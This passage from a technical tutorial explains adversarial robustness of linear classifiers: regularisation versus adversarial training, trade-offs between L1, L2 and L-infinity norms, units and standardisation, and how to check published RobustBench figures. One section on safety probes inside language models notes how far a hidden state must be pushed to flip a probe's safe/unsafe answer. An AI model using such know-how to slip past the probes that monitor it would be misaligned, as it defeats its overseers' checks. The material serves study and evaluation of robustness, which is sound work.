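Under certain conditions, putting the penalty inside or outside the loss makes no difference. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove this for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), which support vector machines use for data that aren't separable. It is zero when s is at least 1, and below that it rises by 1 for each unit that s falls. They give the adversary one total budget c for the whole training set, so that the sizes of all the perturbations add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the data, then for every w and b

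worst-case total loss = total loss + c‖w‖′

A perturbation of size t can raise the hinge loss of an input by at most t‖w‖′. It can reach this bound on any misclassified input, because the loss there already increases at its maximum rate. Since the data aren't separable, at least one input is always misclassified, and the adversary can use its entire budget on that input.

Suppose the classifier has w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the inputs (1, −2) and (−1, 2) have label −1, and the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 0) have label +1. No linear classifier classifies all four correctly, because (0, 0) lies midway between the two negative inputs. The values of s are 5, −5, 10 and 0, so the hinge losses are 0, 6, 0 and 1, for a total of 7. With a shared L2 budget of 1, the adversary can use all of it on (−1, 2), which raises the total by 5 to 12. This increase equals the penalty c‖w‖₂, because c = 1 and ‖w‖₂ = 5.

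The equality can fail if the data are separable. With only the inputs (2, 1) and (1, −2), a shared budget of 0.5 lowers one value of s by at most 2.5. The smallest possible s is then 2.5, so the worst-case loss is still zero, but weight decay adds a penalty of 2.5. The equality isn't exact for the logistic loss either, because its slope is always less than 1.

The shared budget is the condition that matters most for security, because an attacker who evades a deployed classifier can use the full budget on every input. In the four-input example, giving each input a separate budget of 1 raises the total loss by 11. This is more than the shared-budget penalty of 5 but less than the 20 that comes from adding ‖w‖₂ for each input, because the input (2, 1) is still safe and (1, −2) only just reaches the boundary. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative for noise, which is unlikely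 to have its worst effect on every input at once. Their theorem explains why regularisation helps against noise, but it doesn't make weight decay a substitute for adversarial training against an attacker who can alter every input.

*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* also extends the theorem to kernel support vector machines, which are linear classifiers applied to transformed inputs. The guarantee then applies to perturbations of the transformed inputs. A further theorem was meant to relate it directly to perturbations of the original inputs, but Forghani and Sadoghi (2013) give a counterexample in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*.

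The two approaches can also agree when the data are separable. Faghri and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that as λ approaches zero, the direction of the weights found with a penalty λ‖w‖′ approaches that of a maximally robust classifier. Even a tiny penalty determines which of the many separating classifiers we get. In their experiments on synthetic data, training with a small enough λ found the largest margin, while adversarial training found it only with the right ε.

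### The conflict between L1 and L-infinity robustness

L-infinity robustness favours sparse weights and L1 robustness favours evenly spread ones, so a classifier may be unable to have both kinds of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh study this conflict in a model from Tsipras and colleagues, which is also the basis for the earlier task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a small mean with the same sign as the label.

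Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with mean 0.2 in the positive class. One classifier uses only the strong feature, and another adds up the weak ones. At the positive-class mean, the weak features sum to 20. Their weights are all 1, so the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of the weight vector are 100, 10 and 1. The table compares the distance from this mean to the second classifier's boundary with the distance for the strong-feature classifier when the strong feature is correct.

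| Classifier | D1 | D2 | D∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sum of 100 weak features | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

The better choice therefore depends on the attack. An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.4 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.2 to −0.2, but it can't change the sign of the strong feature. An L1 attack with ε = 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it can lower the sum of the weak features by at most 2. With p = 95 percent, the accuracies are as follows.

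| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity, ε = 0.4 | L1, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| sum of 100 weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% |

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, linear or not, can do well against both attacks. If the weak features have mean η and the attack budgets are 2η in L-infinity and 2 in L1, any classifier's error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

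We can see why by comparing two attacked inputs. The L-infinity attack can make a positive input's weak features look negative, and the L1 attack can reverse a negative input's strong feature. Both inputs then have a strong feature that usually points to the positive class and weak features that point to the negative class, and their probability distributions are identical. Any label a classifier gives such an input is therefore wrong for one of the two classes. The same is true with the classes swapped.

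The theorem assumes that the two labels are equally likely and that the features are independent given the label. It also requires budgets large enough to reverse each type of feature completely. With smaller budgets, a classifier can combine both types and withstand either attack to some extent, as the nonlinear classifier did in the earlier task. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are much more complicated than this model, so the theorem doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several types of attack usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against a single type.

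For linear classifiers, Demontis and colleagues are credited with proving a trade-off between robustness in dual norms such as L1 and L-infinity, building on work by Xu and colleagues. In a spam filter, sparse weights limit the effect of small changes to many word counts. But they also let a few words decide the label, so a spammer can evade the filter with a small L1 change to those words.

The same conflict appeared in Galloway and colleagues' experiment with 3s and 7s. Adversarial training in L-infinity concentrated the weights on a few pixels. Turning a small number of pixels white, those with the largest positive and negative weights, then reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The ordinary classifier withstood this attack but not the L-infinity one, and the classifier with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both. Their preference for weight decay therefore depends on expecting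 more than one kind of attack, since adversarial training did better in their results against the L-infinity attack alone.

### Which weights the optimiser favours

A classifier can also end up with a large margin without a penalty or adversarial training. For separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum, since larger weights always reduce it. Many directions of w bring it towards zero, and the optimisation method determines which one training approaches. Faghri and colleagues combine a known theorem about this with the margin equivalence:

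| Method | How it changes the weights | Norm of w it keeps small | Most robust to |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent | in proportion to the gradient | L2 | L2 attacks |
| coordinate descent | only the weight with the largest gradient | L1 | L-infinity attacks |
| sign gradient descent | all by the same amount | L-infinity | L1 attacks |

For example, if we move the origin to the midpoint between the two training inputs from the first table, they become (0.5, 1.5) with label +1 and (−0.5, −1.5) with label −1, and we no longer need b. We start with zero weights, and the two components of the gradient are always in the ratio 1 to 3. Gradient descent therefore gives weights in the direction (1, 3), the same as the L2 classifier. Coordinate descent changes only the second weight and gives (0, 1), the L-infinity classifier. Sign gradient descent changes both weights equally and gives (1, 1),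 the L1 classifier.

In this example the weights point in the right direction from the first step, but in general they only approach it, often slowly. The theorem assumes separable data, an exponential loss and sufficiently small steps, and its guarantee covers only the training inputs. One sentence in the paper's experiments section gives coordinate descent as the method for L2, but the theorem and the rest of the paper show that it should be gradient descent.

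The model's structure also affects which linear classifier gradient descent finds. A two-layer convolutional network without nonlinear functions is still a linear classifier, but its weights are products of the two layers' parameters. Faghri and colleagues show that gradient descent on this network favours weights whose frequency components have a small L1 norm. The resulting classifier is most robust to perturbations whose frequency components are each limited in size.

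When a linear classifier is trained adversarially with gradient descent, the result can depend on both the norm of the perturbations and gradient descent's bias toward a large L2 margin. Feng and Paudice (2026) study gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss with L-infinity perturbations of size up to c in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. They prove that, when the data are separable with an L-infinity margin greater than c, the weights approach the direction with the largest L2 margin around the perturbed inputs. This is the direction a support vector machine would find if each input were replaced with the L-infinity ball of radius c around it.

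For the two centred inputs, this direction is (0.5 − c, 1.5 − c), with any negative entry replaced by zero.

| Training budget c | Direction of w | D∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | (1, 5) | 1.33 |
| 0.5 or more, but less than 1.5 | (0, 1) | 1.5 |

As the budget grows, the weights change from the L2 solution to the sparse L-infinity solution.

An earlier proof of this result required steps that were exponentially small in the dimension. Feng and Paudice allow any constant step size, which is closer to practice. They also show that after t steps, the error in the weights' direction is of the order of ln ln t / ln t, and they prove that it can't shrink faster for one small data set. This ratio falls very slowly, from 0.19 after a million steps to 0.15 after a billion.

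Large steps have another drawback in adversarial training. In ordinary logistic regression, a well-chosen large step size can reduce the loss after T steps from roughly 1/T to roughly 1/T². Feng and Paudice prove that no such general speed-up exists for the adversarial loss. For any sufficiently large T, they construct a data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss goes up again infinitely often.

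Their data set has a single input, with one large coordinate and a huge number of coordinates smaller than the attack budget. The best weights for the small coordinates are zero, but the penalty ε‖w‖₁ pushes each weight towards zero at a constant rate, so a fixed step size keeps overshooting zero. Each overshoot is small, but together they outweigh the progress on the large coordinate. For any one data set, the loss still approaches zero eventually, so the result limits the guarantees we can give in advance about training time.

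### Sparse features before the classifier

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) makes the weights sparse indirectly, by changing the features. Principal component analysis summarises each image with a smaller number of weighted sums of its pixels. The sparse version restricts each sum to a few pixels, about 5 percent of them in the paper's MNIST experiments. If each row of a matrix A holds the pixel weights for one sum, and a linear classifier applies weights u to the sums, then the classifier's weights on the original pixels are Aᵀu, and the distance formula applies to them directly.

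The earlier comparison of 784-pixel classifiers showed that concentrating the weights on fewer pixels can increase the L-infinity distance without changing the L2 distance. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that this benefit depends on the score staying the same, which sparsity alone doesn't guarantee.

Their bound doesn't support their other claim, that sparsity increases the guaranteed L2 radius. The bound depends on the spectral norm of A, which is 1 for ordinary principal components. For sparse components of length 1, the spectral norm is at least 1 and can be larger because the components need not be perpendicular to one another.

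The experiments fit the L-infinity part of the argument best. Steunou and colleagues fed both kinds of features into a small neural network, so the exact formula no longer applied. On MNIST, with a fast gradient sign attack at ε = 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95 percent with sparse features and fell below 80 percent with dense ones. At ε = 0.2, it was about 70 percent with sparse features and near chance with dense ones. Under L2 attacks on MNIST, the two performed similarly for small perturbations, and sparse features did better only for larger ones. They did not test L1 attacks, where sparse weights should do worse.

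## Choosing a norm and checking a reported distance

We can quickly compute the L2, L1 and L-infinity distances to a linear classifier's decision boundary, but a distance is useful only if its norm reflects what an attacker can do. Göpfert and colleagues call the choices of norm and budget "somewhat arbitrary" and advise starting from the kind of perturbation we want to guard against.

### What speaks for each norm

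| Norm | Attacker it suits | What it assumes about the coordinates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | pays for the total amount of change | one unit of change costs the same in each | adding words to an email or removing them |
| L2 | has a limited amount of energy | same unit in each, but the axes may point anywhere | interference with a radio signal |
| L-infinity | can change everything a little | same tolerance in each | rounding errors, faint changes to every pixel |

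Pixels and word counts are natural axes because an attacker can change them one at a time. The features that a neural network learns usually have no natural axes, since a rotated set of features would carry the same information. L1 and L-infinity distances then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. L2 is a safer default here because rotating the axes doesn't change it, but it still depends on the units.

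### What the three norms leave out

A norm gives a perturbation the same size whatever the input, but how visible the perturbation is to people depends on the input. Faint speckles, for example, are easier to see on a clear sky than on grass. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that no norm can match human perception exactly. They still consider robustness in a norm a reasonable minimum requirement, because people often can't see small perturbations.

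Norms also exaggerate the size of shifts and rotations. If a black image of 28 × 28 pixels has one white vertical line, moving the line one pixel to the right turns 28 pixels black and another 28 white, a change of 56 in L1, 7.5 in L2 and 1 in L-infinity. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports that the smallest distances between MNIST digits with different labels are 19.2 in L1, 3.0 in L2 and 0.88 in L-infinity. Moving the line by one pixel is therefore a bigger change in all three norms than turning some digits into others.

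For rotations, an angle is a more natural measure than a norm. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Leaderboard* gives the range of angles over which a prediction provably stays the same.

Robustness in a norm doesn't guarantee robustness to weather either. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4 percent of them correctly, while the three trained to resist L-infinity attacks labelled only 22.0 to 38.8 percent correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which they note helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

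### How units change the distance

Suppose we multiply the second feature of the running example by 10, perhaps by recording it in millimetres instead of centimetres, and divide its weight by 10. Every input keeps its score and label, but all three distances change.

| Second feature | x | w | D1 | D2 | D∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original units | (2, 1) | (3, 4) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.43 |
| multiplied by 10 | (2, 10) | (3, 0.4) | 3.33 | 3.30 | 2.94 |
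| divided by 10 | (2, 0.1) | (3, 40) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

In the second row, a change of 1 in the second feature has little effect on the score, so the attacker gains more by changing the first. If we multiplied the second feature by ever larger numbers, all three distances would approach 10/3, the distance when the attacker can change only the first feature.

Changing a feature's units can also change which classifier looks more robust. The classifier with w = (0, 20) and b = 0 is at an L2 distance of 1 from x, half the distance in the running example. After we multiply the second feature by 10, this classifier's weights become (0, 2) and its distance becomes 10, about three times the running example's new distance of 3.30.

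### Standardising and the Mahalanobis distance

We usually standardise the features by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one unit is one standard deviation. To keep the scores the same, we multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation and adjust b.

If the standard deviations in the running example are 1 and 0.5, the standardised weights are (3, 2), and the distances are 3.33 in L1, 2.77 in L2 and 2 in L-infinity. These distances no longer depend on the original units. If the second feature were measured in millimetres, its standard deviation would be 5 and its weight 0.4, so their product would still be 2.

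Standardising treats the features separately. The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how they vary together, using their covariance matrix Σ. It measures a perturbation r by √(r·Σ⁻¹r), which makes a change small if it follows a common pattern in the data. The distance to the boundary is

|w·x + b| / √(w·Σw)

The denominator is both the dual norm of the weights and the standard deviation of the score over the data. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the score must change to reach zero. It stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features.

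With the same standard deviations as before, the result depends on the correlation between the two features:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.75 | 2.10 |
| 0 | 3.61 | 2.77 |
| −0.8 | 1.84 | 5.42 |

The attacker wants to lower both features. An unusual change counts as larger than an ordinary one, so lowering both counts as a small change if the features usually rise and fall together, and a large one if one usually rises as the other falls.

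Both methods assume, often wrongly, that changes common in the data are easy for an attacker and rare ones are hard. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are almost always black, so their standard deviation is close to zero. Even a faint grey there counts as a huge change, although an attacker can alter a corner pixel as easily as any other.

Standardising can even hide a weakness. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, the input (1, 0) was only 0.1 from the boundary with weights (1, 10). If the second feature is spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, its standard deviation is 0.029. The standardised weights are then (1, 0.29) and the distance is 0.96, almost as large as if the boundary were not tilted.

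The Mahalanobis distance has a further drawback for comparing classifiers. If the scores average zero over the data, the root mean square distance is exactly 1 for every linear classifier, because each distance is the size of the score divided by the scores' standard deviation, which then equals their root mean square. We can avoid this by using the covariance within each class, but a single matrix then has to describe both classes. Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data when the inputs are large. For CIFAR-10 images, the matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries.

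### Probes inside language models

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's internal values to find out what information those values contain. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes on nine language models, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, to separate safe from unsafe prompts. At each layer, they standardised the hidden state, which is the list of numbers the model computes at the end of the prompt, and fitted a logistic regression to it.

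Their "linear margin" is the probe's signed score, not divided by the norm of the weights, so it would be 10 in the running example. Dividing wouldn't change the order of prompts at a single layer, so it would matter little if the only aim were to separate safe from unsafe prompts there. But Sim and Park also use the change in the margin from one layer to the next, and each layer has its own probe. The margin can grow because the next probe has larger weights, even if the hidden state is no farther from the boundary.

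They also use a "centroid margin", the L2 distance to the average unsafe hidden state minus the L2 distance to the average safe one. This isn't the distance to a boundary either. Suppose the unsafe average is at (−1, 0) and the safe average is at (1, 0), so the boundary halfway between them is the vertical axis. The points (3, 0) and (10, 0) both have a centroid margin of 2, but they are 3 and 10 from the boundary.

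We could divide each score by the L2 norm of its probe's weights, but we would still have to choose the units. Using the standardised weights gives a distance in standard deviations. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) instead divides each weight of its probe by the feature's standard deviation, which converts the weights back to the model's own units. In the running example, this changes the weights from (3, 2) to (3, 4) and the L2 distance from 2.77 to 2.

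The model's own units are not obviously better. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) points out that we can multiply a hidden layer by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the linear layer that follows. This changes the distances between the network's hidden states but not its predictions. When Cain did this to a small network trained on handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but roughly one in six of each input's ten nearest neighbours changed. The experiments didn't include language models.

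Researchers haven't settled on a convention. Cain describes whitening, which makes Euclidean distance equal to Mahalanobis distance, as one option. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tries both the ordinary Euclidean norm and a norm based on the covariance of the vectors that represent the model's vocabulary.

Someone who attacks a language model through its prompt can change the hidden state only by changing words, and the distance to a probe's boundary doesn't show how many words they would have to change. The distance is easier to interpret for someone who can edit the hidden state directly, because the L2 distance in the model's own units is the length of the shortest vector they would have to add to flip the probe's answer.

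### Common calculation errors

The running example shows how to recognise three common errors. The last row of the table uses the two correctly classified inputs from earlier, (2, 1) and (1, −2), whose L2 distances to the boundary are 2 and 1.

| Error | Reported | Correct | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| giving the score as the L2 distance | 10 | 2 | multiplying w and b by 10 changes the result |
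| dividing by the L1 norm for D1 | 1.43 | 2.5 | D1 is smaller than D2 |
| dividing by the L-infinity norm for D∞ | 2.5 | 1.43 | D∞ is larger than D2 |
| giving the average when the smallest distance matters | 1.5 | 1 | an attack with a smaller budget succeeds |

A quick test of a reported distance is to move x that far along the shortest path to the boundary in the chosen norm and check that the score becomes zero. If D1 were 1.43, lowering the second coordinate by 1.43 would bring the score to zero, but it only brings it to 4.3. If D∞ were 2.5, lowering both coordinates by 2.5 would bring the score to zero, but it brings it to −7.5, past the boundary. When b is 0, D2 also can't exceed the length of x, which is 2.24 here, so a reported D2 of 10 is impossible.

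Averaging the distances is an error if every input must withstand an attack, because then only the smallest distance matters. Wu and Yu, however, argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that the average is the better indicator of robustness. They trained a logistic regression to separate handwritten 0s from 1s and found that the smallest distance grew during training while the average shrank. The smallest distance alone would not have shown that most of the digits had moved closer to the boundary.

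The average distance can also mislead, because a few distant inputs can raise it. When the attack budget ε is known, the most useful number is the accuracy that remains under attack. If no distance is negative, the average gives an upper bound on this accuracy, because the share of inputs farther than ε from the boundary is at most the average divided by ε.

Two of Wu and Yu's results conflict under this limit. One of their MNIST networks has an average L2 distance of 1.40, so at most about 70 percent of images should be farther than 2 from the boundary. Yet 97.33 percent withstood an attack that allowed perturbations of size up to 2. The network misclassifies too few images for negative distances to explain the gap. Either the estimated distances are much too small or the attack missed many successful perturbations. Both are plausible, since the distances come from an approximate lower bound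 and a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful perturbation.

### A checklist for published results

1. **Norm:** Which norm limits the perturbation, and does it fit what an attacker can do?
2. **Budget:** How large a perturbation does the result cover, and does the ranking hold at other sizes?
3. **Units:** What is the scale of the inputs, and did the researchers apply the budget before or after standardising?
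4. **Input limits:** Did the altered inputs have to stay within the permitted range?
5. **Bound:** Is the distance exact, an upper bound from an attack or a lower bound from a proof?
6. **Share of inputs:** How many inputs did the researchers test, and how did they count misclassified ones?

Testing only one budget can be misleading. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 conference papers on robustness, and 12 used a single budget. They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. The table gives the error rates for two of these networks.

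| L-infinity budget | Adversarial training | Training with a provable bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training looks better at the smallest budget and much worse at the largest.

To judge whether a budget is large, Risse and colleagues suggest comparing it with the smallest distance between inputs that have different labels. For CIFAR-10, they found 0.27 in L-infinity and 3.61 in L2. Accuracy and robustness must conflict once the budget reaches half this distance, not the full distance as they write, because the point midway between two inputs is equally close to both and a classifier can give it only one label. The limits for CIFAR-10 are therefore about 0.135 and 1.8, well above the common budgets of 8/255 (0.031) and 0.5. For a collection of German traffic signs, the smallest L-infinity distance is 0.07, which puts the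 limit at 0.035, only slightly above the same 8/255 budget.

Errors in units are easy to miss. Some papers write the budget 8/255 as 8 because they use brightness values from 0 to 255. If software divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25 and then applies a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change each original pixel value by at most 2/255, and the network will look more robust than it is.

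### Two results from RobustBench

Croce and colleagues' leaderboard lists the most robust CIFAR-10 networks for each norm. The top L2 entry is from Wang and colleagues (2023), and the top L-infinity entry is from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024 as of July 2026.

| Check | L2 result | L-infinity result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.5 | 8/255 |
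| Units | colour values from 0 to 1 | colour values from 0 to 1 |
| Input limits | altered values stay between 0 and 1 | altered values stay between 0 and 1 |
| Bound | from attacks, not proved | from attacks, not proved |
| Correct without attack | 95.54% | 93.68% |
| Correct under attack | 84.97% | 73.71% |

The percentages are out of 10,000 test images and count misclassified images as failures. In the L-infinity test, the network mislabelled 632 images without any attack, the attacks changed the labels of another 1,997, and the remaining 7,371 kept their correct labels. A better attack might change some of those labels too, so the true share of robust images is at most 73.71 percent.

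The L2 network's higher score doesn't show that it is more robust, because the two tests use different norms and each budget includes perturbations that the other excludes.

The kind of bound can change which network ranks first. Bunzel names a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust in L-infinity, with 75.28 percent correct under attack. Croce and colleagues give MeanSparse 73.10 percent, which puts it second. If both results are for the same network and test, the lower one is closer to the true value, because each is an upper bound. For this reason, RobustBench accepts results from outside attacks and looks for the lowest known value.

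The number of images matters as well. In a demonstration on 50 images, Croce and colleagues' quick attack left a network with 52 percent accuracy, although the network scores 59.53 percent in the full test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set, and fewer attacks, and its accuracies were about half a point above the leaderboard's. Chance alone can easily cause a difference of that size with 2,500 images.

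Neither result measures how much accuracy on unaltered images the network lost in becoming robust. Bunzel compared every robust network on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity networks were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary network, and the L2 networks were 7.7 points less accurate. They were 7.6 and 3.5 points less accurate, respectively, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.
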